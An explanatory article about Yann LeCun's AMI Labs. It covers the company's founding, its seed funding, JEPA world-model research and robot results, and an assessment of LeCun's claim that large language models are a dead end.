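# AMI Labs: Yann LeCun's World-Model Company

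## What is AMI Labs, and who founded and funds it?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) is an artificial intelligence research company with headquarters in Paris. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun founded it with a small group of colleagues in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta after twelve years. The company wants to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves, mainly from video and other sensor data, and investors have put in about a billion dollars. Most of the industry has focused on systems that learn chiefly from text, an approach LeCun thinks cannot produce human-level intelligence. He also rejects the argument that AI could end humanity.

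LeCun is known for his work on neural networks, programs that run on adjustable numbers tuned on examples instead of hand-written rules. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design still used in phone cameras and medical scans, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). He spent his early career at AT&T Bell Labs and has taught at New York University since 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook and co-founded its research laboratory, FAIR, which he directed until 2018 before staying on as chief AI scientist, according to the Associated Press (2025). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about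 the technology's risks.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next piece of text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action, such as what a bottle will do if the hand holding it lets go. LeCun defined it on a podcast as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

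Fei-Fei Li, who founded the San Francisco start-up World Labs, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Her description includes how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured, so it is partly about picturing a scene, while LeCun's definition is about acting in one. AMI Labs builds its world models on LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details.

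### Leaving Meta

The name AMI is older than the company. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a talk LeCun gave in Paris in February 2025, in which he said that Meta called this line of research Advanced Machine Intelligence and that he and his colleagues pronounced the initials "ami", French for "friend". They disliked the usual term, artificial general intelligence, because LeCun thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. The goals he listed in the talk are almost exactly the ones AMI Labs now advertises, namely memory, reasoning, planning, safety by design, and world models learned from the senses.

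Meta was still focused on LLMs. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, its flagship LLM, and the launch went badly. The team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the entire generative AI group. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* includes long extracts from that interview. LeCun has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLMs after the first Llama, so he was well placed to observe these events but was not directly involved in them.

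In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a team working on "superintelligence". Zuckerberg then regrouped the company's AI work under a new division, Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang, according to a Reuters story excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Plans To Exit To Launch Startup*. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs. Former employees had already told Fortune (2025) that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as commercial teams took priority over long-term research.

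LeCun has explained his exit at least three times, with a different emphasis each time. In January 2026, he told the *Financial Times* that Wang was "inexperienced" and did not know how research works, that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", and that staying had become "politically difficult". He believed that plenty of people at Meta would have liked him to stop publicly calling LLMs a dead end. He was milder with MIT Technology Review the same month, saying that FAIR had done very well at research but Meta had done less well at turning that research into products. He called closing FAIR's robotics group a strategic mistake, but saw no reason for hard feelings. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he credited Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief with having backed his work. He said world models were a poor fit for Meta because they will first be useful for running factories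 and engines, while Meta exists to connect people.

All three versions can be true, but they all come from LeCun, and the last best suits a company hoping to do business with Meta. Outside reporting does support the sequence of a weak Llama release, a costly change of leadership, and a research lab's loss of standing.

The press first reported on 11 November 2025 that LeCun planned to leave Meta. He confirmed the reports on 18 or 19 November (accounts differ) and said he would stay until the end of the year. The company was founded in Paris on 15 December, before he had formally left. It launched publicly on 10 March 2026, when it also announced its funding. Some profiles, including Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, date the launch to January 2026.

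### Founders and staff

LeCun is executive chairman and does not run the company day to day. He told the *Financial Times* that he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old". He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had half hated being a director at FAIR and preferred working on research projects. He has kept his chair at New York University, where he teaches one class a year and supervises doctoral students, and he still lives mainly in New York.

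The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, a former colleague of LeCun's in Meta's AI group who later founded Nabla, a French health-technology company whose software drafts doctors' notes. Laurent Solly, previously Meta's vice-president for Europe, is chief operating officer. Saining Xie is chief science officer, Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer, and Michael Rabbat is vice-president for world models.

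Sources differ on who co-founded AMI Labs. The company's website follows the words "Founded by a globally distinguished team" with seven names, the six above and Min Lin, and so appears to count them all as co-founders. Trade coverage tends to name fewer. HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance 'World Models' to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026) credits only LeCun and LeBrun, and Nabla's own announcement credits only LeCun. Nolan (2026), writing for *Fortune* at the launch, described Solly as joining the venture, which suggests that he arrived after it had begun. At least three of the seven, LeCun, LeBrun and Solly, had worked at Meta.

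### The seed round

In December 2025, before the company launched, LeCun was seeking €500 million (then about $586 million) at a valuation of about €3 billion (roughly $3.5 billion), according to Smith (2025), *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*. Smith noted that such a high valuation for a company without revenue had increased worries about an AI investment bubble.

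He got considerably more than he had asked for. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) gives the total as $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. This was a seed round, a new company's first substantial outside funding, and at the time it was the largest that any European start-up had raised. *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026) reports LeCun's joke that the people involved had stopped calling it a seed round and called it a "coconut" round.

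Press figures for the company's value differ for a dull reason. Investors can quote a price for a company before their money goes in or after it. The $3.5 billion is the earlier figure, "not including dollars raised", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Adding the new cash gives

$3.50 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion,

so if all the money went into new shares, the new investors hold a little under 23 percent of the company between them. Other reports leave the distinction out. The *Wired* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*, for instance, has the financing valuing the start-up at $3.5 billion and leaves the reader to guess which figure that is. Currency adds to the muddle, since the same round appears as $1.03 billion, €890 million and S$1.31 billion depending on where the newspaper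 is.

The valuation hardly changed between December and March, while the size of the funding round nearly doubled. If the December valuation also excluded the new money, the original plan would have given outside investors about 14 percent of the company. The founders gave up a larger share in return for more cash, which is a reasonable trade since they expect years of research before any sales.

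Five investors led the round together: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment office. Industrial investors include Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and the French industrial group Marcel Dassault. Singapore's state investor Temasek also took part, as did Sea, the Singaporean owner of the shopping platform Shopee. The individual investors include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Mark Cuban, an American entrepreneur; and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Rosemary Berners-Lee. AMI Labs has not published how much each investor contributed, but SBVA, an investment firm with close ties to Korean industry, has disclosed that it put in €30 million, a bit over 3 percent of the total. This appears to be the company's only round so far, as The Next Web was still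 describing AMI Labs by its seed money in July 2026.

### Paris, and three other cities

LeCun chose Paris partly to make a point about Silicon Valley. "Silicon Valley is completely hypnotized by the current models of generative AI," he told the AI-Pulse conference in December 2025, adding that research of this kind had to happen elsewhere. He had already persuaded Facebook to open a FAIR laboratory in Paris in 2015. He also sees a market for the company, and told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments want a credible frontier AI company that is neither Chinese nor American.

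French investors also joined, including Bpifrance, the state investment bank, through its digital venture fund; the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel; the advertising group Publicis; Artémis, the Pinault family's holding company; and the Mulliez family association, whose members own the Auchan supermarkets. President Emmanuel Macron texted LeCun when news of the company broke, but LeCun has declined to reveal the message.

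LeCun presents AMI Labs as a global company, and it is not a French national project. Much of its capital is American, including money from Bezos and Nvidia, which is slightly at odds with its pitch to governments that want independence from the United States. The company also had offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore from the start. The New York office is in SoHo, near LeCun's university. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, promotes the city as a key base for the company, and two of the investors are based there.

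AMI Labs has four offices on three continents, which is a lot for a firm of its size. Nolan put the staff at about a dozen in March 2026, the most recent public headcount, or about $85 million of funding per employee. The company was hiring at the time and is probably larger now.

### Partners, products and the promise of openness

AMI Labs has one announced partner, Nabla. On 18 December 2025, Nabla (2025) announced an exclusive partnership that gives it first access to AMI Labs' world models. Nabla hopes to use them for medical AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. LeBrun remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist while running AMI Labs. LeCun was a founding investor in Nabla and has long advised it. The deal gives AMI Labs a real setting in which to try its models, but it is weak evidence of outside demand because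 LeBrun and LeCun have interests in both companies.

Meta did not plan to invest in AMI Labs, but LeCun said when he left Meta that the two companies would work together and that some of the research would overlap with Meta's commercial interests. He has since said that Meta might become AMI Labs' first client.

Besides health care, the company lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices and robotics as its markets. LeCun's favourite example is a plant with thousands of sensors, such as a steelworks or chemical factory, or a complex machine such as a jet engine. He argues that no current technique can model such a system as a whole. A world model trained on the sensor readings could predict how the plant would respond to a change before an operator made it.

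It is hard to say when AMI Labs' technology will go on sale, partly because the published estimates refer to different things. In January 2026 LeCun expected early "baby" versions within a year, a date that is almost here, and full-scale systems a few years after that. The company planned to focus on research at first, with no product to sell for around five years. Before leaving Meta, LeCun had said that world models might need about a decade to mature.

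LeCun intends to do much of the work in public. He argues that AI is becoming a platform and that most platforms end up as open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse the code. He says that OpenAI has become closed, Anthropic was never open, and the main open models are now Chinese. In his view, this leaves much of the world choosing between American companies and Chinese systems that must avoid subjects such as Tiananmen Square. He told MIT Technology Review that venture capitalists like the open approach because many of the small companies they back cannot afford to train their own models.

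He has a separate proposal along these lines, called Tapestry. Each participating country, university or company would train a copy of a shared model on its own data and machines. It would keep the data and send only the resulting parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to a central server, which would average all the contributions into one open model.

AMI Labs' own commitment is looser. Its website promises to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source", and Built In says the company will publish research and contribute open tools while also developing products to license. Under those terms, AMI Labs could publish its papers and code but withhold the trained models and data, which are often the expensive parts. It has also promised Nabla first access, which is valuable only if others have to wait.

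## How does a JEPA world model work, and what has it been shown to do?

Suppose a ball balances on a ridge and will roll to position −1 or position +1, with equal chance. A program must name one position, and its penalty is the square of its miss. If it answers g, its average penalty is

½(g + 1)² + ½(g − 1)² = g² + 1.

This error is smallest at g = 0, the top of the ridge, where the ball never ends up. A network that learns to predict video frames by squared error has the same problem. Its prediction for each pixel moves towards the average of the possible values, which blurs the picture.

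LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed predicting a representation, which is a list of numbers, instead of the picture itself. In his JEPA design, encoders turn what the system has seen, x, and what comes next, y, into representations. A predictor estimates the representation of y from that of x, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the actual representation. The predictor can also take as inputs an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and a latent variable, z, which stands for whatever x leaves open. For the ball, z could be a left-or-right choice, and the predictor would give a different estimate for each direction.

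The encoder can drop unpredictable details because the model doesn't have to generate the next frame. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, as opposed to the path of a moving object. "JEPA is not generative AI," LeCun told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

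Predicting representations does not by itself prevent averaging. If the encoder gives the two resting places different representations and the predictor has no z, squared error pulls the prediction to the midpoint between them. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the equation showing that, under squared error, the best prediction is the average future representation given what the predictor knows. The encoder can avoid this averaging by leaving out which way the ball went. Leaving out such detail is fine for grass, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs to know its direction. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, which LeCun and his colleagues built for controlling robots, have no z and rely on the action and the recent frames to determine what happens next.

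The ball example is also a limited argument against generative models, which produce the data itself, because it applies to models that must give one best guess. Many modern generative models draw a sample instead, so they would output −1 half the time and +1 the other half, but never 0. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes how sampling yields several plausible futures rather than one compromise. World Labs' Atlas also samples.

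Sampling has problems too. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 papers in *From Generation to Simulation* and concluded that generative world models learn the visual patterns in their training data rather than the physical laws behind them. Objects appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different effects at different times. LeCun's better argument is that a model that must produce every blade of grass uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter for planning.

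### Collapse, and two ways to prevent it

Unlike a model that predicts pixels, a JEPA can reach zero loss without learning anything. The pixels of the next frame are fixed, but a JEPA predicts a representation of that frame, which comes from an encoder that is still learning. If the encoder and predictor both output 0 for every input, the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the representations still vary, but only along a few directions.

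LeCun's paper set four aims for avoiding collapse, according to reading notes with the same title, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022). The representations of x and y should each contain as much information as possible about their inputs. The representation of y should be easy to predict from that of x. And z should carry as little information as possible, because if it could hold all of y, the predictor could get the answer from z alone. Turning these aims into a training procedure has been messy, and Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the effort to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

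V-JEPA 2 uses a slowly updated target encoder. The system keeps two copies of its encoder, one for x and one for y. Training adjusts the first copy in the usual way but never adjusts the second to reduce the loss. The second copy's parameters are a running average of the first's:

new target = m × old target + (1 − m) × current encoder,

with m close to 1. Training therefore cannot drag both copies straight to a constant. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, note that the procedure does not generally minimise any well-defined quantity, so there is little theory to explain when it will fail.

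Balestriero and LeCun, working at Brown University, New York University and Meta, replaced the slow copy with an explicit penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation). Their version of JEPA that uses it is LeJEPA. SIGReg pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. They proved that, for a given total spread, this shape keeps errors lowest across a broad family of tasks that might later use the representations.

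Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg checks its shadows. It picks random directions, projects the representations onto each one to get a plain list of numbers, and scores how far each list departs from a bell curve. A theorem of Cramér and Wold guarantees that if every such shadow is right, the whole cloud is right. An encoder that always outputs 0 casts a spike in every direction and earns a large penalty. The full loss is

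prediction error + λ × SIGReg,

where λ sets the balance between the two and is the only setting that needs much tuning. With a simple linear classifier on top of its fixed representations, a LeJEPA network labelled 79 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test.

SIGReg prevents collapse, but it may not produce the isotropic Gaussian distribution that justified it. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania found that LeJEPA's representations are not isotropic in practice. The prediction term ties a representation's length to its direction, while in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. They wrote a looser penalty that shapes length and direction separately, and it matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The exact Gaussian target therefore looks less essential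 than Balestriero and LeCun's theory suggests.

### Planning with a world model

A trained JEPA only predicts. To make it act, researchers add a search procedure, which works much the same way in V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a representation, and does the same for a picture of the goal.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, each one or more steps long.
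3. For each sequence, the predictor computes the representation that should follow the first action, then feeds that back in with the second action, and so on to the end.
4. The planner measures how far each predicted end lies from the goal, keeps the best sequences and draws a new batch that resembles them. It repeats this several times and settles on one plan. (This is the cross-entropy method, a standard search technique.)
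5. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new picture, and plans again.

Changing the goal requires a new picture but no new training. In LeCun's wider design, the planner would also penalize action sequences that break safety rules.

Planning many steps ahead is the main difficulty. Each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten choices at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. Replanning after every move limits the damage from errors but does not help the system plan further ahead.

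### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

Meta's FAIR laboratory developed V-JEPA 2 with the Quebec institute Mila. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, both now at AMI Labs, were on the core team. The team first trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict the representations of the missing parts. This stage used no action data. On a test of kitchen videos, the resulting model's top five predictions included the action that would start one second later 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous best system. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

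The team then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings included the arm's position but not what the task was or whether the attempt succeeded.

The team tested V-JEPA 2 on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with no further training and one ordinary camera. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot runs and then from all of Droid. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task.

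| Task (average success in two laboratories) | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each trial counts for five points, so the two systems are about equal at moving a box. The gaps on the cup are too large to attribute to chance. After training on 62 hours of robot data, the system picked up a cup and put it down correctly four times in five with an arm in a room where it had never operated, which is a real achievement.

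The system also relied on human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the team divided the job into short stages by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The team also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the system has to infer from the image alone which way the arm will move. Assran and colleagues list both as limitations.

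The same paper directly tests LeCun's point about computation. In one of the laboratories, the team gave the same planning job to Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after training it further on Droid. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many candidates, which makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos reached the target position in 80 percent of trials. It grasped the box in 20 percent, the same as V-JEPA 2, but never grasped the cup or picked up and placed either object.

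This is good evidence that planning by generating video took a lot of computation in 2025. It is weaker evidence about generative models in general, because Meta's researchers ran both models in the comparison themselves. They believed they were the first to report using Cosmos to control a robot, so they had no expert setup to copy.

### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is far smaller, and its published tests are all in simulation. Its authors work at Mila, New York University, Samsung and Brown. They include LeCun, who signed as a professor at New York University, and none of them lists AMI Labs as an affiliation.

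LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and can be trained on a single graphics card in a few hours. It learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels, using only two loss terms: the prediction error and SIGReg. PLDM, the earlier JEPA closest to it, needed seven. DINO-WM avoids collapse by using a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. LeWorldModel describes each image with about 200 times fewer units of data than DINO-WM does, so it plans up to 48 times faster, in under a second.

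Maes and colleagues tested it on four tasks. It beat both rivals at Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and at Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a set pose. It came slightly behind DINO-WM at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm. It lost to both in Two-Room, the easiest task, which only requires moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect SIGReg caused this loss, because a world with so little variety cannot fill a many-dimensional Gaussian cloud.

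Two months later, the same five researchers and seven others reran several of these comparisons in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an open-source benchmark. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 94 percent of the time, DINO-WM 92 percent and PLDM 78 percent. On the cube, the more visually complex task, LeWorldModel succeeded 72 percent of the time and DINO-WM 86 percent. Simple imitation, which copies recorded actions and has no world model, scored 75 percent on Push-T and 84 percent on the cube, where it beat LeWorldModel.

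The original paper also measured "surprise", the gap between the model's predictions and what happened next. Surprise rose sharply when an object teleported to a random place. It rose less when an object abruptly changed colour, and that rise was not statistically significant. This suggests that the model had learned something about how objects move and was, by this measure, less sensitive to colour.

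### What the training can recover

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a representation matches the real state of the world. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, the first of the two preprints that Tech Times attributed to LeCun's "research circle" in the spring of 2026, gives conditions under which a LeJEPA representation does. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, New York University and Brown, treat the state of the world as a set of hidden numbers, such as positions and speeds, which some unknown process turns into images. They proved that, under those conditions, the best possible LeJEPA encoder recovers the numbers exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection of the axes. They checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, taking some standard results from the literature as given.

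Any function of the hidden numbers can be split into a straight-line part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If the hidden numbers have a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next, the straight-line part also has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, those are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. LeJEPA's training favors representations that match as closely as possible from one moment to the next. Quadratic and higher parts in the encoder's mapping make that match worse, so the best mapping has only a straight-line part.

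The conditions are strict:

- The hidden numbers vary independently of one another.
- Their overall distribution stays the same over time.
- Change consists of a predictable part plus independent random noise.
- Each hidden number follows a Gaussian distribution, and its predictable part is a fixed fraction of its current value.
- The representation has as many dimensions as the world has hidden numbers.

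A further theorem shows that the error grows gradually as training falls short of its optimum, so a small shortfall is tolerable. The Gaussian condition is harder to relax, because Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds meeting the first three conditions, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution.

They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they trained the encoder on random Gaussian poses, a linear formula could recover 95 percent of the variation in the joint angles from the representation. When they trained it on recordings of the arm carrying out a task, the overall figure never rose above 50 percent. They recommend collecting data by something close to random exploration. That would be difficult in the steelworks and jet engines that LeCun hopes to model, because operators work hard to prevent random variation in how they run.

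Another reason joint angles are a poor fit is that they wrap around, with 359 degrees next to 1 degree, and no bell curve does this. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, a follow-up from September 2026, shows that the Gaussian's special status does not extend to all such curved spaces, and argues that the target shape should match the geometry of what the model is learning.

The theorem about learning also covers only recovering the state of the world from images, so a system still has to learn how its actions change that state. If it learns both, a planner that uses distances between representations will find the same plan as one given the true state.

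### How current models break

The second preprint, the stable-worldmodel benchmark, also tested the models on slightly changed scenes, and all of them did badly. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8 percent to 6 percent when the background changed colour, to 12 percent when the agent did, and to 22 percent when the block it had to push did. Changing the background cut PLDM's success rate from 50.8 to 6 percent and DINO-WM's from 20 to 10 percent. The starting scores of 50.8 and 20 percent, from which these drops are measured, are well below the 94 and 92 percent in the standard Push-T comparison.

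Maes and colleagues also found that the size of a model's prediction errors is a poor guide to whether its plan will succeed. That makes the earlier surprise test less reassuring. A change in an object's colour barely registered as surprise, yet a different background colour is enough to ruin the planning. The finding is more credible because LeCun and his co-authors on LeWorldModel reported it about their own system.

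Qiao and colleagues, at Central South and Yanshan universities in China, offered an explanation in October 2026. A JEPA can avoid collapse and still lose the information that matters for control. Training favours whatever is easy to predict, such as the colour of a wall, which stays the same from frame to frame. The effect of a small push is harder to predict, and learning it may reduce the loss only slightly. Varied scenery alone can give the representations a healthy-looking overall spread. SIGReg checks only that spread, not which action led to which representation, so it cannot detect the problem.

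The remedy adds a small network that infers the robot's action from the change between two representations, so the encoder has to preserve the effects of actions. A second round of training adds mild visual noise to the images while holding the small network fixed. On Push-T with strong noise, success rose from LeWorldModel's 15.3 percent to 81.5 percent, though training on weaker noise of the same kind must have helped. A shift in colour saturation is a better test because it was not part of the training, and success under that shift rose from 14 to 62 percent.

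*AdaJEPA* (June 2026) lets the world model keep learning while it is in use. Each time the system replans, it makes one small update to the model using its latest observations. This raised success rates when the researchers changed the shapes, the lighting, the layout of a maze or the physics, for example by making the moving object lighter so that the same force moved it faster.

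## Is LeCun right that large language models are a dead end?

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful but argues that making them bigger and training them on more text will not produce human-level intelligence. He repeated this view in Paris in July 2026, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He is probably right about a model that only learns to continue text. But LLM-based systems now do several things he said they could not do, and the leading ones have moved some way from the design he first criticised.

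### Compounding errors

An LLM writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and each new token depends on those before it. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that this makes long answers unreliable. Suppose each token has probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and the model never recovers. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

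(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, that is about 37 percent. With n = 1,000 it is about 0.004 percent.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are poor. Errors cluster at the hard steps instead of occurring independently, and much of a program or proof is routine once the main idea is right. Current models also correct mistakes by writing out their reasoning, running their code, reading the error messages and trying again. If a model repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 per token, and it can write 10,000 tokens with the same 37 percent chance of success it previously had with 100. LeCun is still partly right, since any constant rate of unrepaired mistakes will ruin a long enough task, and it is unclear how low that rate can go.

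METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to that human time. The "time horizon" is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, e in LeCun's formula would have to be about seven in a million.

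The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that one leading model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's older test had too few long tasks to separate the strongest models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Models could therefore get through that range with little improvement, though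 today's horizons are far beyond it.

Data from inside the AI companies give LeCun more support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the usual extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, a METR-style extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from a general capability index, so it is not a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

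OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its agents in September as able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can finish some jobs that would take a person days and still fail more than one in five of the everyday requests that would take a person 15 minutes. LeCun was right to expect unreliability, but his formula greatly overstated how fast it would grow with length.

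### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's second argument is that text carries too little information. He went through the arithmetic again in an interview that Yang (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported in November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes a token that comes to between 0.6 × 10¹⁴ and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and a person would need thousands of years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have delivered about two megabytes a second:

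16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A small child has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as the model has from the whole public internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The estimate is reasonable, but bytes are a bad measure of learning. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, the equivalent of several thousand novels. Video is repetitive from one moment to the next, whereas text is a condensed record of what people thought worth writing down. LeCun has answered that repetition is useful, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related. That is a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't establish how much a system can learn from a byte of video compared with a byte of text.

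LeCun's own research also suggests that the quantity of data is not the main obstacle. V-JEPA 2 trained on video more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old's waking life, and it still needed human help to pick up a cup and put it down. Children born blind receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, yet they grow up with ordinary human intelligence. Their development shows that a huge stream of visual data isn't necessary, though it doesn't show that text is enough, because they also learn from touch, hearing and their own movements.

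Even if LeCun is right about models that learn only from text, he could still be wrong about today's leading models, which also learn from images and from the results of their own attempts at tasks.

### Reasoning, planning and the pushed table

LeCun has also argued that LLMs cannot reason, plan or foresee the consequences of actions. He gave his best-known example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun thought this was too obvious for anyone to have written down, and said even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text.

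By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer the question. One right answer is weak evidence of understanding, particularly because the podcast had made the example famous and later models may have trained on text about it. But LeCun had claimed that text could never teach the rule, and that claim failed quickly. People seldom state the rule, but they often write about spilled drinks and shaken shelves, and those sentences only make sense if the rule holds.

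AI's mathematical results from late 2026 are much harder to dismiss, because producing them takes reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The method refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for many other results. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, with a proof that the Lean program checked. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

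LeCun now concedes much of this. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is far less predictable than language, according to ifeng's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But "predictable" poorly describes a proof that had eluded everyone for decades. In both programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the answer, which suits reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all centred on programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

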